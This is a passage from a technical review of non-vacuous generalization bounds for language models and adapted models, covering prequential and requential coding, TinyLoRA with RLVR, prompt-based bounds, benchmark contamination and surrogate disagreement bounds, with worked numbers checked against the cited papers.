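| Tokens per parameter | C | Azuma (nats) | Freedman-type bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.104 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 0.0104 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| 1,900 | 0.0011 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

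Small models trained for a long time get the tightest guarantees on the generalization gap, provided that rounding to 3 bits doesn't damage them more than it damages compute-optimal models.

### Measurements on Pythia

To measure the terms that depend on the model, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its makers at EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can pick one with close to 20 tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues quantized the models to 4 bits with GPTQ, a method that rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error. They set δ to 0.01 and estimated the losses from 10,000 randomly chosen tokens with their contexts. (For a subsample of this size, a Hoeffding allowance like the one in the earlier bounds would be about 0.2 nats.)

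The loss variation fell with model size and closely followed

$$0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54}.$$

This gives 0.75 for 70 million parameters, 0.39 for 1 billion and 0.31 for 6.9 billion. The floor of 0.27 is plausible because even a perfect model's losses would vary, since an unlikely next word has a higher loss than a likely one.

The quantization gap also fell with size, because larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded to the same number of bits. These trends come from only a handful of models. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues dropped the 12-billion-parameter model and interpolated the two smallest points.

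The bound on the gap tightens only slightly with scale. At 4 bits per parameter, C log V and $\sqrt{2C}$ add up to 2.0 nats for every model in the family. The decline in loss variation from 70 million parameters to infinitely many lowers the bound by less than half a nat. The bound on the risk improves more, because larger models also have a lower training loss. For the bound on the gap to approach zero, C has to fall, and at a constant number of tokens per parameter this requires a code whose length grows more slowly than the parameter count.

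### Prequential coding

Quantization can't provide such a code, because it stores every weight. A billion-parameter model has learned almost nothing just after training starts, but its quantized file is already as large as it will be at the end.

Prequential coding describes a model through its training data instead. The sender and receiver start with the same random weights and training program. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's current probabilities, which takes as many bits as the model's total log loss on that batch. Both sides then train on the batch, which keeps their models identical, and move on to the next one. At the end, the receiver has all the training data and the final model. The total code length is the area under the training loss curve.

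This is a valid code for the model, but it is too long to give a useful bound because it includes all the training text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens with an average loss of 2.7 nats during training and 2.6 at the end, the code takes 54 billion nats. C is therefore 2.7, and C log V alone is 29 nats, well above the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues therefore subtract the cost of the text. Given the final model, the training data takes 52 billion nats. The remaining 2 billion nats, or about 3 bits per parameter, are their estimate of the information in the model. On a chart, this is the area under the loss curve but above the final loss. The argument relies on the symmetry of information, a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which says that up to small terms

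$$K(h) = K(X, h) - K(X \mid h),$$

where X is the training data.

For compute-optimal Pythia models, the estimated amount of information a model holds grows roughly as $N^{0.5}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, would hold only about 10 times as much information. This could explain why larger models are easier to quantize, because their capacity grows faster than the information they store.

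Scaling laws for the loss also suggest that the information grows sublinearly with the data. If the loss exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to $D^{-\beta}$, the area between the loss curve and the final loss grows as $D^{1-\beta}$. *Neural Scaling Universality* uses $\beta = 1/3$, which would make the information grow as $D^{2/3}$, faster than the square root of the data but slower than the parameter count.

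If the square-root estimate holds, C shrinks as $N^{-0.5}$ and every term that depends on C goes to zero. The slowest terms are proportional to $\sqrt C$ and shrink as $N^{-0.25}$, so halving them requires a model 16 times as large. For small models, the prequential estimate gives a looser bound than quantization does. The crossover is at about 20 billion parameters according to the paper's text and about 30 billion according to a figure caption. Both sizes are extrapolated well beyond the largest model measured.

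### Why the prequential estimate is not a guarantee

A generalization bound requires an upper limit on the model's description length, which is estimated by subtracting K(X|h) from K(X, h). The length of the prequential code is an upper limit on K(X, h), but the difference is guaranteed to be an upper limit only if the number subtracted is no larger than the true K(X|h). The final model's log loss on the data is an upper limit on K(X|h), so it may be too large, and the difference may then be too small.

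Suppose someone trains a model for one pass on uniformly random tokens. The loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. The final weights still depend on the tokens, since each batch changed them slightly. With enough computation, a decoder might recover some of the tokens from the weights, even though the model's predictions reveal none of them. K(X|h) would then be smaller than the log loss, and the true K(h) would be larger than zero.

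Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the estimate is not rigorous for this reason. They add that the symmetry of information doesn't guarantee that the short program for the model runs in a reasonable time. This problem matters for their measure, which counts only what a learner with limited computing power can extract, but a generalization bound places no limit on the decoder's running time.

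The estimate of $N^{0.5}$ is therefore evidence about how information in models scales. The Pythia bounds with 4-bit files do not depend on it.

### Requential coding

*Requential Coding*, which Shikai Qiu, Marc Finzi and colleagues posted in July 2026, replaces the subtraction with a proper code. It starts from the observation that most of the information in a training set makes no difference to what a model learns. A different random batch from the same source would have trained the model about as well, so the code shouldn't have to specify the exact batch used.

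The method trains two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher usually learns from real text, while the student learns only from text that it generates itself and the teacher selects. At each step:

1. The sender and receiver use the same random seed to generate the same list of candidate batches from the student.
2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
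3. The sender transmits only the candidate's position in the list.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

If the teacher and student agree completely, the sender can always use the first candidate, and the message is very short. If the teacher gives some text eight times the student's probability, the sender has to look through roughly eight candidates to find it, and sending its position takes about 3 bits. On average, a message takes about as many bits as the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, and the receiver doesn't need the teacher to decode it.

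Qiu, Finzi and colleagues shorten the code further by averaging the teacher's recent weights, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to follow. They also periodically reset the teacher to the student's weights and retrain it on real text until it regains its earlier loss. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. Retraining uses extra real text, but the student is paused meanwhile, so the code doesn't grow.

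For compute-optimal language models, the code takes close to 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, C log V and $\sqrt{2C}$ add up to about 0.64 nats, compared with 2.0 nats for 4-bit files. Excluding the smallest models, bits per parameter also fall as a power law in model size, which agrees with the sublinear growth in the prequential estimate. The language models tested had at most about 1 billion parameters, so the claim that the gap vanishes at much larger sizes is still an extrapolation.

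Some of the clearest figures come from models that predict English text one character at a time. There are 96 possible characters, so uniform guessing gives a loss of 4.56 nats. With the data fixed at 2 billion characters, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. With 20 characters per parameter, the certified gap for the largest model was 0.26 nats.

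In another experiment, a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the complexity term rose faster, and the bound was tightest after about one pass. This matches the usual worry about overfitting, although the code may exaggerate the effect because each training step adds to the code and nothing is removed, even if the model later forgets what it learned.

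Nobody has written one of these files in full for a large model. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters and 4,000 training steps would need a 25,000-bit message for each step, and finding each message would mean searching through about $2^{25{,}000}$ candidates. Smaller blocks make the search feasible but lengthen the code. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues instead sample the student's training text directly from the teacher, which gives the same distribution of students, and add up the KL divergences. This takes 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

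This shortcut is legitimate in principle because a bound needs only the length of the file. It gives an estimate of the expected length, and the paper proves a limit on how much the actual length would vary around it. For a 100-million-parameter model, this limit was below 1 percent with 99 percent confidence by the end of training. A strict certificate would have to add this margin to the estimated length and the extra 1 percent to the failure probability, but neither would change the bounds much.

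Finzi, Qiu and colleagues compared the length of the requential code with the older prequential estimate on four groups of datasets and found that the estimate was typically several times larger. The prequential estimate is a heuristic that could in theory be too low, but in these experiments it was higher than the length of a valid code. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods describe different models. The requential code describes the student, which never trained on the real text directly, and its guarantee doesn't extend to the teacher. Applying the method to an existing model would require training a student to imitate it, and the bound would cover the student.

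## Bounds for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts

Requential coding needs about one bit per parameter because it must describe everything a model has learned since random initialization. Most people who train language models start from a pretrained one and adapt it with a small weight update or just a written prompt. If the pretrained model is independent of the data used to compute the bound, it is part of the decoder, and only the update or prompt counts toward the compressed size.

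A 4-billion-parameter model takes 64 billion bits to store at 16 bits per weight, but an update that makes it better at math problems can take fewer than 8,000. Updates often have to be even smaller, because many adaptation datasets are small. With 1,000 labeled examples and δ = 0.05, keeping the complexity term in an error-rate bound to 0.2 limits the update to about 100 bits.

### TinyLoRA

LoRA updates don't fit into such a budget. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even a rank-1 update has about 3 million trainable numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can shrink an update to a single number. It changes a weight matrix $W_0$ to

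$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of $W_0$, which splits the matrix into directions ordered by how strongly it acts along them. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest directions. The $P_i$ are random r-by-r matrices generated from a fixed seed. Training adjusts only the u numbers $v_i$, and several weight matrices can share the same $v_i$. A decoder that has the base model can recompute everything else.

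The paper tests TinyLoRA mainly with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program checks them, and training makes passing answers more likely. The program might compare the final number with the known solution or run generated code against tests. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with RLVR raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, from 76 to 91 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83 percent when it trained 13 numbers. The size of the gain depends on the setup, since another table lists 88.2 percent for the same model before training.

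Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs smaller updates because it supplies less information. If the model writes k answers to a prompt and each one passes or fails, the rewards carry at most k bits. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of a solution, including arbitrary choices of wording. They also suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs, so training only has to change its style, for example by making its answers longer.

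### Safety judges

Lamb and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for their safety judges, but each label is either "safe" or "unsafe" and so carries at most one bit. LoRA-GT, their variant of TinyLoRA, uses one shared scale factor and produced the 80-bit update mentioned earlier. The table shows how much the countable hypothesis bound adds to the error rate for an update of that size on each of their four datasets.

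| Dataset | Labeled examples | Complexity term for 80 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20 points |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16 points |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 3.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 1.0 point |

Ordinary LoRA updates on BeaverTails took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to encode. Even the shortest would have a complexity term of 0.96, and every LoRA bound in the study was vacuous. LoRA-GT had the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss. On BeaverTails, it had error-rate bounds between 16.9 and 22.6 percent, but its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's, mostly because it trains so few parameters and partly because of rounding.

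The base models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, but their size affected the bounds less than the length of the update did. When Lamb and colleagues ranked five kinds of update by length, the ranking matched the order of the bounds in 39 of the 40 cases.

### Bounds for randomly sampled answers

The log loss of a model on a given text is a fixed number. The reward in RLVR is not, because the model samples its answers at random and may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend the countable hypothesis bound to this case. (An earlier section mentioned ddkang's blog post about the same work.)

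They use a known method called the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, a language model gives every token a score, which determines the token's probability. Sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and choosing the token with the highest total. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.9 and "no" has 0.1. The score for "yes" is then about 2.2 higher, so "no" is chosen only if its random number exceeds the one for "yes" by more than that, which happens one time in ten.

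Once the random numbers are fixed, the answer is a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the model. The distribution of the noise doesn't depend on the model, so the usual proof applies. Let A(h) be the model's expected accuracy on new prompts, and let Â(h) be its average accuracy on m prompts with n answers to each. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h,

$$A(h) \;\ge\; \hat A(h) - \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\log 2 + 2\log C(h) + \log 2/\delta}{2m}}.$$

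This is a lower bound because higher accuracy is better. The proof splits the error into two parts. The prompt part is the difference between the model's accuracy on all possible prompts and its accuracy on the m prompts in the dataset, with the noise averaged out in both. The generation part is the difference between that averaged accuracy on the m prompts and the accuracy of the n answers actually drawn for each prompt. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the prompt part using the m independent prompts and the generation part using the mn independent answers, with half of δ for each. With 64 answers per prompt, the bound on the generation part is an eighth of the bound on the prompt part.

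The same argument covers a model that uses tools over several turns, as long as the tools are deterministic, like a database that always returns the same result for the same query.

The Gumbel construction matters if the noise could have influenced training. When the evaluator draws new answers after training, the model is already fixed, so the generation part needs no union bound over hypotheses. If the evaluator also picks a random subsample of the prompts, the ordinary allowance for subsampling also covers the randomness of the answers. A simpler proof could therefore drop the generation part, which loosens the bound by at most one percentage point in the published results.

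### Progressive RLVR

The datasets have about half a million prompts or more. According to ddkang, a penalty of about 0.1 with 500,000 prompts requires an update of a few kilobytes at most. The formula gives a limit of roughly 14,000 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes.

TinyLoRA can meet this budget, but training it directly with RLVR gave poor results. A single pass or fail at the end of a long answer gives little information about which tokens were responsible. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose Progressive RLVR, which searches with a large update but keeps only a small one. The bound still holds because it depends on the final model, not on the search that produced it.

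A teacher is first trained by RLVR, using a rank-64 LoRA update with no limit on file size. A student then learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal for every token. Both use the same frozen base model, Qwen3.5-4B, but the student has only a TinyLoRA update with 3,984 trained numbers, 16 for each of 249 weight matrices.

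Finally, they round these numbers to five levels. A list of 3,984 entries would take about 9,250 bits if the five levels were equally common, but it takes fewer because some levels are much more common than others. For the code and general-knowledge students, more than 80 percent of the entries have the same value near zero. An adaptive arithmetic code stores the list. It estimates each level's frequency from the entries already encoded, so the file needs no frequency table. The five level values take another 80 bits, and 4 bits record the choice of five levels from a list of ten options.

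The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times smaller. Without distillation, the lower bounds on accuracy were about 15 points worse on average. Replacing TinyLoRA with rank-1 LoRA made the bounds vacuous at every number of levels tested.

### How large the certified updates are

Zhu and colleagues computed bounds in four domains with δ = 0.05. They measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts, with 64 answers to each. The bounds were 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's.

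For math, code and general knowledge, they report a prompt penalty of 7 to 8 points. Solving the formula for C(h) gives an update of between 6,200 and 9,300 bits, or about one kilobyte. The paper's appendix lists the actual sizes, from which the penalties follow directly:

| Domain | Prompts | Update size (bits) | Prompt part | Generation part | Subsampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
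| Math | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Code | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The last four columns are in percentage points. The math update agrees with the estimate. The code and general-knowledge updates are about half as large as the reported penalties imply, so either the main text overstates those two penalties or the appendix describes different files. The totals match the published range of 6 to 11 points, but math and text-to-SQL set the two ends of that range, so the match doesn't show which explanation is right.

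The last allowance, for subsampling, is slightly too small. The researchers tried ten different numbers of levels and report the best bound. The 4 bits in the file account for that choice in the prompt part, but not in the subsampling part. If they compared all ten on the same 4,096 prompts, the allowance should be 2.8 points instead of 2.2.

The 51-point improvement is for text-to-SQL, where the model turns a question into a database query. The base model got about 4 percent of these tasks right. An answer counts only if it is inside particular tags, so the student may have gained many of its points by learning the required format. The bound guarantees that the improvement carries over to new prompts from the same source, but it doesn't distinguish better formatting from better queries.

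Training also used only a small part of each dataset. Each run had 200 steps of 64 prompts, so it used at most 12,800 prompts. With three learning rates each for the teacher and the student, the total is at most 76,800, about a sixth of the math prompts and 3 percent of the text-to-SQL prompts. The rest could have served as an ordinary test set. With 4,096 unused prompts, a test-set bound would subtract only 1.9 points from the measured accuracy, and it would apply to the more accurate teacher without any compression.

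Zhu and colleagues use such a bound to test students outside their own domain. For example, a math student's training is independent of the code prompts, so its bound on those prompts has no complexity penalty. In nine of the twelve combinations, the bound exceeded the base model's accuracy. The math student did best, with a bound 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy on general knowledge.

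### Prompts as hypotheses

A prompt can adapt a model without changing any weights. The set of possible prompts is countable, and the probability a language model assigns to a prompt can serve as the prior. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text matches an image. To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a short text for each class and picks the class whose text matches the image best.

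They searched for these texts greedily, adding at each step the token that most improved training accuracy. The complexity term depends on −log P of the texts, where P is the probability LLaMA-7B assigns to them. For comparison, they computed bounds with a uniform prior over all token sequences of the same length.

| Dataset | Prompts | Test error | Bound, uniform prior | Bound, LLaMA-7B prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
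| CIFAR-10 | Greedy search | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Greedy search | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet | Written by people | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

These bounds are much tighter than the data-free bounds for networks trained from scratch, which were 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and about 93 percent on ImageNet. But CLIP had already learned to recognize images, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't explain why CLIP itself generalizes.

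Even the uniform prior works fairly well because prompts can hold so little information. Ten prompts of ten tokens each contain at most 1,600 bits, while random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would contain about 166,000. As the share of random labels rose, the prompts' accuracy fell on both the training and test images, so the prompts could not memorize them.

The benefit of the language-model prior may be somewhat overstated. The published CIFAR-10 values imply that LLaMA-7B encodes a ten-token prompt in only about 14 nats. That seems low for text from a greedy search, since a short English question takes about 40 nats in the experiments described next. At 40 nats per prompt, the CIFAR-10 bound would be about 9 percent instead of 6.3 percent.

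With only 20 images per class, the bounds rose to 63.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 63.7 percent on CIFAR-100, while the test errors were 13.8 and 36.7 percent. A standard linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features had lower test errors, 3.8 and 19.8 percent, but its bounds were vacuous.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to improve bounds for small datasets with a better prior. Their prior is the probability of the prompt given a description of the task, which is placed before it. In their experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash classified online comments as hate speech or not, and the description states the goal as finding labels for hate speech detection. An automatic search proposed prompts for 200 steps and, in most runs, chose the one with the best bound. The bounds hold with 90 percent confidence, and the table adjusts them to the same sample size.

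| Prompt | Prior | Cost of the prompt (nats) | Test error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | No description | 39.6 | 0.145 | 0.818 |
| Written by hand | Task description | 26.9 | 0.145 | 0.644 |
| Optimized for accuracy | Task description | 83.3 | 0.141 | 0.953 |
| Optimized for the bound | No description | 44.5 | 0.149 | 0.734 |
| Optimized for the bound | Task description | 17.4 | 0.112 | 0.468 |
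| Optimized for the bound | Learned description | 28.9 | 0.104 | 0.587 |

The prompt "Is this hate speech?" has the best bound. It is the only non-vacuous one, meaning that it is below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. The paper gives 160 examples for the adjusted column, but the formula reproduces the column's values only with about 250. With 160 examples, the best bound would be 0.61, so all the bounds would be vacuous.

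The search also tests promising prompts on more examples, so the sample size depends on the results, and a theorem for a fixed sample size doesn't apply. The learned description comes from prompts that an earlier search on the same task had found, so it is a valid prior only if that search used different examples.

With so few examples, the description length of even a short question adds a lot to the bound. If someone had written "Is this hate speech?" without looking at the data, the prompt would count as fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality would then add only 0.07 to the prompt's error of 0.131 on 250 examples, giving a bound of about 0.20.

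### Describing a model by its training examples

Sample-compression bounds encode a model by listing the training examples that determine it. Bazinet and colleagues define such a model by a subset of the training data called the compression set, an optional short message, and a fixed procedure that rebuilds the model from both. A decision stump, for example, compares one feature of an input with a threshold. If the threshold comes from a training example, the compression set is that example, and the message gives the feature and the direction of the comparison.

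The bound uses the error on the other examples, which did not help determine the model. The researcher chose which k of the m examples to keep after seeing the data, so a union bound has to cover all $\binom{m}{k}$ choices. The compression set therefore adds about $\log\binom{m}{k}$ nats to the bound's complexity term, plus a small amount for specifying k, regardless of how long the examples are.

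This suits few-shot prompts, which show a language model several solved examples before the real question. Suppose a researcher picks 8 of 10,000 labeled examples. Specifying which ones, in order, takes about 74 nats, and the complexity term in the bound on the error rate for the remaining 9,992 is about 6.4 percentage points. Encoding the text of the 8 examples instead, at 100 tokens each and 3 nats per token under the prior, would take 2,400 nats and raise the term to about 35 points.

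Bazinet and colleagues applied Pick-To-Learn, the retraining procedure described earlier, to fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They also extended the theory from error rates to losses such as the log loss.

The best bounds for Pick-To-Learn rely on a stability property, sometimes called preference, which means that removing examples outside the compression set doesn't change which examples the procedure selects. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) proves that the best known bound for such procedures can't be improved in general. The paper constructs a case that reaches the bound in the limit.

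Sample compression doesn't help with ordinary pretraining. Every document affects the weights a little, so the compression set would be the whole corpus, leaving no documents to test on.

### If the base model has already seen the data

All these bounds for adapted models assume that the base model is independent of the data used to compute the bound. If the base model was pretrained on the same prompts and answers, a very short update could make it repeat them.

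Suppose a third of the math prompts leaked into pretraining, and the adapted model scores 40 points higher on those than on new ones. Its measured accuracy would be 13 points too high, which is more than the 10.9 points the bound subtracts. Including the base model in the file would restore the guarantee but make it useless, because a 4-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per weight would have a complexity term of about 78, while accuracy can't exceed 1.

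Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence of such leaks in Qwen2.5, an earlier generation of the model that Zhu and colleagues used. Its pretraining data probably included problems from widely used benchmarks. Other studies had reported that RLVR improved scores even with random or incorrect rewards. When Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave steady improvements.

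Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and they mention earlier exposure to similar problems as a possible reason. A very small update can therefore mean that the task required little new learning or that the base model had already learned the answers, and it tightens the bound equally in both cases.

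Comparing the bound with the base model's accuracy on the same prompts doesn't correct for leaked answers, because training might improve recall of those answers more than it improves the ability to solve new problems.

The papers differ in how they deal with this assumption:

- Akinwande and colleagues say openly that a bound may be invalid if CLIP trained on the images used to choose the prompts. They couldn't check, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed CLIP's training data. They cite an analysis in the CLIP paper that found only a small effect from overlap with test datasets.
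- Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that their benchmarks were part of the base models' training data. But the largest, BeaverTails, comes from a public training set for safety models, so a developer of safety judges could easily have used it.
- Zhu and colleagues treat the base model as fixed and don't discuss contamination. Their general-knowledge prompts include MMLU and ARC, two benchmarks that had been public for years before the release of Qwen3.5.
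- Madras and colleagues don't discuss it either, although their hate speech dataset is also public.

Searching the pretraining data for exact copies would not be enough, even where that data is available. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training data that contained benchmark problems translated into Chinese, some with a changed final question. These copies share almost no word sequences with the originals, but a model can still learn the answers from them.

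New data is a better safeguard. For math, a generator like the one Wu and colleagues built can produce enough unseen problems for a bound, though only of simple kinds. For safety judgments or legal questions, someone would have to collect and label examples after the base model's release. Such datasets are small, which is why the updates have to be so short.

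## Whether the bound covers the model people use

A bound covers only the exact predictor in its theorem, and people often use a different one. Lotfi and colleagues' 12.12-bit bound is for a SubLoRA model that writes ungrammatical text, and their LLaMA2 bounds are for versions with 2 to 4 bits per weight. Zhu and colleagues' bounds are for students that are less accurate than their teachers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) calls this mismatch a major limitation, because a 2-bit copy of LLaMA2 can be much worse than the original.

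How much this matters depends on the modification. Restricted training degrades the model most, and it raised GPT-2 small's loss by about 6 bits per token. Quantization usually degrades the model far less, and many people run quantized models anyway, so the certified model can be the one in use. A bound on a smoothed model's top-k error also covers the unsmoothed model, but a bound on the smoothed model's log loss does not.

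A bound for the compressed copy doesn't necessarily hold for the original model, even though the original usually has a lower training loss. The digits that rounding removes could hold memorized details of the training data, which lower the training loss without helping on new data. To extend the guarantee to the original, we need to know how the two models compare on new data.

### Adding an error rate and a disagreement rate

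Call the original model f and the compressed one, its surrogate, h. Wherever f is wrong and h is right, the two must give different answers. Therefore

$$R(f) \;\le\; R(h) + P\big(f(X) \ne h(X)\big).$$

Suppose f is a large model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, and h is a surrogate for f with a short description. A countable hypothesis bound puts h's error rate at no more than 10 percent, with 99 percent confidence. The two models disagree on 100 of 5,000 new reviews, so the exact binomial bound puts their disagreement rate at no more than 2.5 percent, also with 99 percent confidence. f's error rate is therefore at most 12.5 percent. Each bound can fail with probability 1 percent, so the confidence in the sum is 98 percent.

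| Step | Data needed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the surrogate's error | Labeled examples, which can include its training data | The bound must charge for the surrogate's description |
| Bound the disagreement | New inputs, without labels | Neither model may depend on these inputs |

The original may have trained on all the labeled examples, and its own description length doesn't appear anywhere.

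This method counts some mistakes twice. If the original never errs and the surrogate errs on 8 percent of inputs, they disagree on exactly those inputs, and the sum is 16 percent. In general, the sum is at least 2R(h) − R(f). The method also can't show that the original is better than its surrogate, even when the original is much better.

### Certifiable surrogates

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, turn this argument into bounds that they can compute for any classifier. (The same three researchers wrote the 2025 paper on sample compression.) If f and h disagree on k of n new inputs, their first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

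$$R(f) \;\le\; R(h) + \overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k, n, \delta),$$

where the last term is Langford's exact binomial bound on the disagreement rate. A second theorem covers losses that change by at most K times the change in the predicted probabilities:

$$R(f) \;\le\; R(h) + 2K\,\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{d}{2},\, \frac{\log 1/\delta}{n}\right).$$

Here d is the average total difference between the two models' probabilities, and kl⁻¹(q, c) is the largest p for which kl(q‖p) is at most c. This theorem also allows a PAC-Bayes posterior as the surrogate. Log loss satisfies the condition only after smoothing, and K can then be as large as the number of classes divided by α. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, K is about 500,000, which makes the bound useless. A third theorem handles log loss by comparing the two models' losses directly, but it needs labeled data that f didn't train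 on, and the same data would give an ordinary test-set bound for f.

All three theorems assume independent data points. They place no restrictions on the original's architecture or training.

The first experiments certify a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Bazinet and colleagues set aside 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. They chose each surrogate by its own bound, without looking at the disagreement, so the condition of independence holds. The bounds on the originals' error rates hold with 99 percent confidence:

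| How the surrogate gets its guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| SubLoRA update to a pretrained network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes with a learned prior | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Best method for selecting a non-random subset | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| Original's test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |

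The bound for the best surrogate has no complexity term. The surrogate is trained on a random part of the labeled data and tested on the rest. The next two rows depend on held-out data almost as much. Their surrogates start from networks pretrained on 20 to 70 percent of the training data and learn very little afterwards. The SubLoRA updates take about 300 bits, and the KL divergences are below 5 nats. On CIFAR-10, the SubLoRA surrogate hardly improves on its pretrained network, if at all. These bounds certify the original, but they don't show that it has a short description.

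Double counting explains much of the looseness on CIFAR-10. The SubLoRA surrogate has a test error of 14.95 percent and a bound of 20.15 percent, and disagreement adds another 14.9 points. With that surrogate, more data could not bring the original model's bound below about 24 percent.

For language models, the team fine-tuned DistilBERT and GPT-2 to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, so these results don't concern text generation. The surrogates were frozen pretrained models with SubLoRA updates of about 2 kilobytes. The team trained them partly on the original models' predictions for the roughly 2.8 million reviews set aside to measure disagreement. Since the surrogates depend on those reviews, the bound must include each surrogate's description length twice, once for its error and once for its disagreement with the original model.

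The loss in this experiment is the Huber loss, which ranges from 0 to 0.18. DistilBERT has a bound of 0.059 and a test loss of 0.012, while GPT-2 has a bound of 0.152 and a test loss of 0.010. Bazinet and colleagues call both bounds non-vacuous, but uniform guessing between two classes has a Huber loss of 0.08, so GPT-2's bound is vacuous by that standard. Their K is twice as large as it needs to be for two classes, and correcting it would lower GPT-2's bound to about 0.10, which is still above 0.08. Their bounds on the error rate are below 50 percent for both models, which is better than random guessing.

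The disagreement term is also useful without any bound on the surrogate. When the team quantized the fine-tuned models to 4 bits, the best versions were guaranteed to have an error rate within about 2 percentage points of the original's. Someone who has tested the original but deploys the 4-bit version needs this kind of guarantee. In a test on MNIST, 1,000 to 2,000 unlabeled inputs were enough for a tight disagreement bound.

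Bazinet and colleagues suggest that the token-level bound could extend their approach to text generation. For top-1 error, this requires no data beyond the training text, because the conditional risk keeps the training contexts unchanged and a model's top guess depends only on the context. Anyone with that text can count how often two models' top guesses differ. Suppose the original LLaMA2-7B and its 2-bit version had the same top guess in 90 percent of Amber's contexts. The original's conditional error rate would then be at most 57.6 percent, which is the 2-bit version's bound of 47.6 percent plus 10 percentage points for the contexts where the guesses differ.

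### A bound for unmodified image networks

Than and Phan try to bound the original network directly. They divide the space of possible inputs into K regions and count the training examples $m_i$ that fall in each one. For an error rate, their theorem states that

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\hat u \log\tfrac{1}{\delta_1}} + (\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\log(4K/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{2T\log(4K/\delta)}{m},$$

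$$\hat u = \frac{\gamma}{2m} + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{m_i}{m}\Big)^2 + \gamma^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\log\frac{2K}{\delta}},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ. T is the number of regions that contain training examples, and γ is a constant, about 1.03 in the experiments. The stated assumptions are independent data points, a bounded loss and a partition that depends on neither the model nor the training set.

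They used 1.28 million ImageNet training images to compute the bound for 30 image classifiers from the software library PyTorch, the largest with 645 million parameters. They did not include any language models. With 200 regions and 95 percent confidence, every bound is far below the 99.9 percent error of random guessing.

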